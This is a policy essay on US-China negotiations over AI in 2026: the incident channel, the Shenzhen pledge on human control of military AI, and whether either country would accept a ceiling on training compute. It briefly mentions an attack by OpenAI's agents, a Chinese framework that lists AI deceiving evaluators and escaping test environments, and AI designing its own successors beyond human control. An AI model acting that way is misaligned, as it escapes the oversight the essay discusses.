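| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should stay under human control | What that requires of their armed forces |

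Nothing in the table limits how either country develops AI.

The two governments describe even these modest agreements differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the official summaries of the May summit and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. On AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke more broadly about AI serving human civilisation, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Non-state actors such as hackers and terrorists are an easy first subject because neither government has to give up anything of its own to oppose them.

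The September texts are closer to each other. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the same points. But the White House also said the presidents had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence".

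The White House gave no opening date for the channel, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, and the governments had not agreed on which incidents would justify using it or what they would have to tell each other. For example, it is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about an incident like the July attack by OpenAI's agents, or how soon.

Sun Bingyan, of the University of International Relations in Beijing, told the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix that the two countries needed to sort out which questions concern safety risks, which concern rules for research and development, and which incidents to report promptly. A ceiling on training compute would be a rule for research and development. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing advanced models before release,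 which is the closest either government has publicly come to discussing such rules.

China's commerce ministry confirmed that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead both the dialogue and the consultations. That makes it easier to exchange a limit on AI for concessions on tariffs, rare earths or chips, but a treaty would also need people who understand data centres and inspections. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, but the subjects will be hard to separate while the same officials are in charge of trade and AI.

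### The Shenzhen meeting and the November talks

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese companies' ability to rent chips. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

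No written statement from the meeting contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary says that both countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention any limit on military systems. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm every strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. For now, the agreement is best described as an American account of a conversation, which the Chinese summary neither contradicts nor fully supports.

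The next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. There seems to be no public report of its results, or even that it took place. If officials did meet, they may have kept the results for the presidents, who expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But the lack of a report is no reason to think that officials discussed limits on training.

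### The American answer to a slowdown

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

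The letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A government could do everything the letter asks, including paying for research into inspections, without accepting a training ceiling. The research would still make a later ceiling easier to check.

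Trump rejected a slowdown in September. He told reporters after Xi's visit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year and possibly a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most measurements put the lead at four to eight months. By Amodei's reasoning, a longer lead would give the United States more room to slow down, but Trump used the lead he claimed as a reason not to share anything with China.

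At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he sounded more flexible, saying that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft would clearly not meet that condition. A ceiling well above anything American companies planned to train might meet it, but would do very little to slow AI down.

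Bessent separates agreements on how armies use AI from competition over who builds the best models. In the CNBC interview, he said that attacks using AI came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On this view, a ceiling that let China catch up would weaken American defences even if China complied with it. The argument is weaker if the ceiling also limits the models that attackers use, though attackers could still get more out of existing ones.

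The administration has been more willing to restrict AI companies than these remarks suggest. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone for several weeks. Nolan reports that officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

These decisions show that the government will accept real costs to American companies when it sees a threat to national security. But the decisions restricted access to finished models, and there is no sign that officials tried to limit the training of the next ones. An export-control order would be a poor tool for limiting training inside the United States.

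The record suggests that Washington would resist any ceiling that made it lose its lead, but would accept limits on the use or release of dangerous models much more readily. Another serious incident could change this quickly, since the administration dismissed AI diplomacy until Mythos and then reversed its position within weeks.

### The Chinese answer

Beijing has neither accepted a slowdown nor rejected one as clearly as Trump has. On September 14, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about calls to slow frontier AI and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesperson replied that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express, reads this as an objection to Amodei's framing of the proposal, since the ministry took no position on any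 particular way of slowing down.

Xi's statements are just as general, and a government could make them sincerely while still training the largest models it could afford. According to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, Xi said at the White House in September that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Xinhua reported that he called for human control again in Shenzhen.

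Chinese technical guidance has changed more since Geneva. TC260, a national standards committee, has published AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which lists AI systems improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments among the risks. In 2024, the Chinese delegation had treated similar worries as academic. The framework also asks developers to check safety during training. It is only guidance, but it gives the two governments a shared list of dangers to start from.

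China's binding rules would need major changes before regulators could use them to enforce a ceiling. They apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms, but outside evaluators don't have the right Amodei proposes to follow a model through training. Zhao adds that releasing a model's parameters for download may not clearly count as offering a service to the public. A ceiling would have to cover every large training run, including runs for models a company never releases. The United States has no federal ceiling on training compute either.

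Chinese officials have repeatedly raised export controls. On November 13, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more cooperation on AI and opposed treating too many subjects as security matters, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) from VOV, Vietnam's national radio. On December 4, the foreign ministry accused the United States of trying to build a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

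A joint statement by China and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, both supports international rules for military AI with a role for the United Nations and calls for continued dialogue on export controls, according to the Egyptian site El Balad. If this reflects what Beijing wants, it would ask for relief from the controls in any serious negotiation over a ceiling, and would prefer to present the result as part of a wider international system rather than as an American plan.

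China has complained about the controls but still held talks while they were in force, so relief may be less of a condition than officials imply. Bessent also spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing may now care more about chipmaking machines and memory than about finished American chips, or may just want Washington to stop adding restrictions.

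Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. This proposal and the American order in June are probably the closest the two governments have come to parallel restraint. Both have shown that they are willing to stop some AI systems from leaving the country, and they could try to agree on which ones, though such an agreement would not limit what each builds for itself.

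Chinese scholars have discussed a slowdown in more detail than officials have. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), researchers at a Fudan University centre in Shanghai examine Anthropic's June proposal for a pause. They argue that a training run in a private data centre is harder to inspect than a missile silo, and that no independent body exists to check. They also suspect a commercial motive, since Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public three days before making the proposal.

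Their objections apply to the United States as much as to China. In May, eight American companies agreed to run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, which the researchers think will make oversight harder. They also point out that when Anthropic called for a pause, it was reportedly helping the National Security Agency (NSA) design offensive cyber operations. Americans usually worry about whether China would let inspectors in, but a Chinese negotiator could ask whether the United States would allow them into its military data centres, and would probably want an answer before letting them into any in China.

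The researchers expect little from a pause led by companies, because they think states decide how fast strategic technology develops. In May, their centre was more hopeful about governments and called the long-term prospects for cooperation between the two countries promising. These are academic views, and the foreign ministry has not adopted them.

### Divisions in the United States

American companies disagree about who should set the pace. In June, OpenAI argued that elected governments, not companies, should decide. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI's chief scientist later signed the July letter. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, has accused Anthropic of using warnings about risk to suppress cheaper open-source competitors. These companies would accept a ceiling more readily if it applied to all of them at once, but they would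 still disagree about the level, because some are closer than others to their next very large training run.

The administration has divisions too. Bessent criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's approach to chip restrictions, then played down the difference in November. Security agencies that rely on frontier models would have strong reasons to oppose both a low ceiling and foreign inspectors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the NSA reportedly kept using Mythos. In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

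Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Some want to go much further than Trump. In a post, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, but one member's post is weak evidence of what a majority would pass. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, so it could not pass on Democratic votes alone.

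After the September summit, Democrats warned against loosening restrictions on chip sales to China. Some of the Democrats most willing to limit AI may therefore refuse to loosen them, even though that is the concession most likely to bring China into an agreement.

### Divisions in China

Disagreements in China are harder to see because officials rarely argue in public, but companies' finances offer some clues. In May, the Los Angeles Times put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies. Zhao points out that investors' demand for growth can push a company to release products faster, while high computing costs can force it to delay training. A ceiling could spare a poorer company from matching American spending, but it might also make investors harder to persuade that the company could ever take the lead.

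Chinese companies are also becoming less dependent on American chips. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's. Until recently, Chinese developers rarely used domestic chips for pretraining. If these efforts succeed, China will have more chips suited to large training runs than the earlier estimates indicate, and its developers may gain less from a deal that offers American hardware in exchange for limits on training compute.

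Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. That gives it a reason to resist strict rules on human approval. It might care less about a ceiling on training compute, as long as it could keep using existing models and keep inspectors out of its data centres.

Chinese local governments could obstruct a ceiling even if the national leadership wanted to comply. Their officials earn promotion partly through growth and investment, and many see data centres and AI companies as sources of both. During the air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their factories, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Local officials would have similar reasons to hide chips from a count, so Beijing would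 probably need its own teams in the data centres before it could vouch for the numbers it gave to foreign inspectors.
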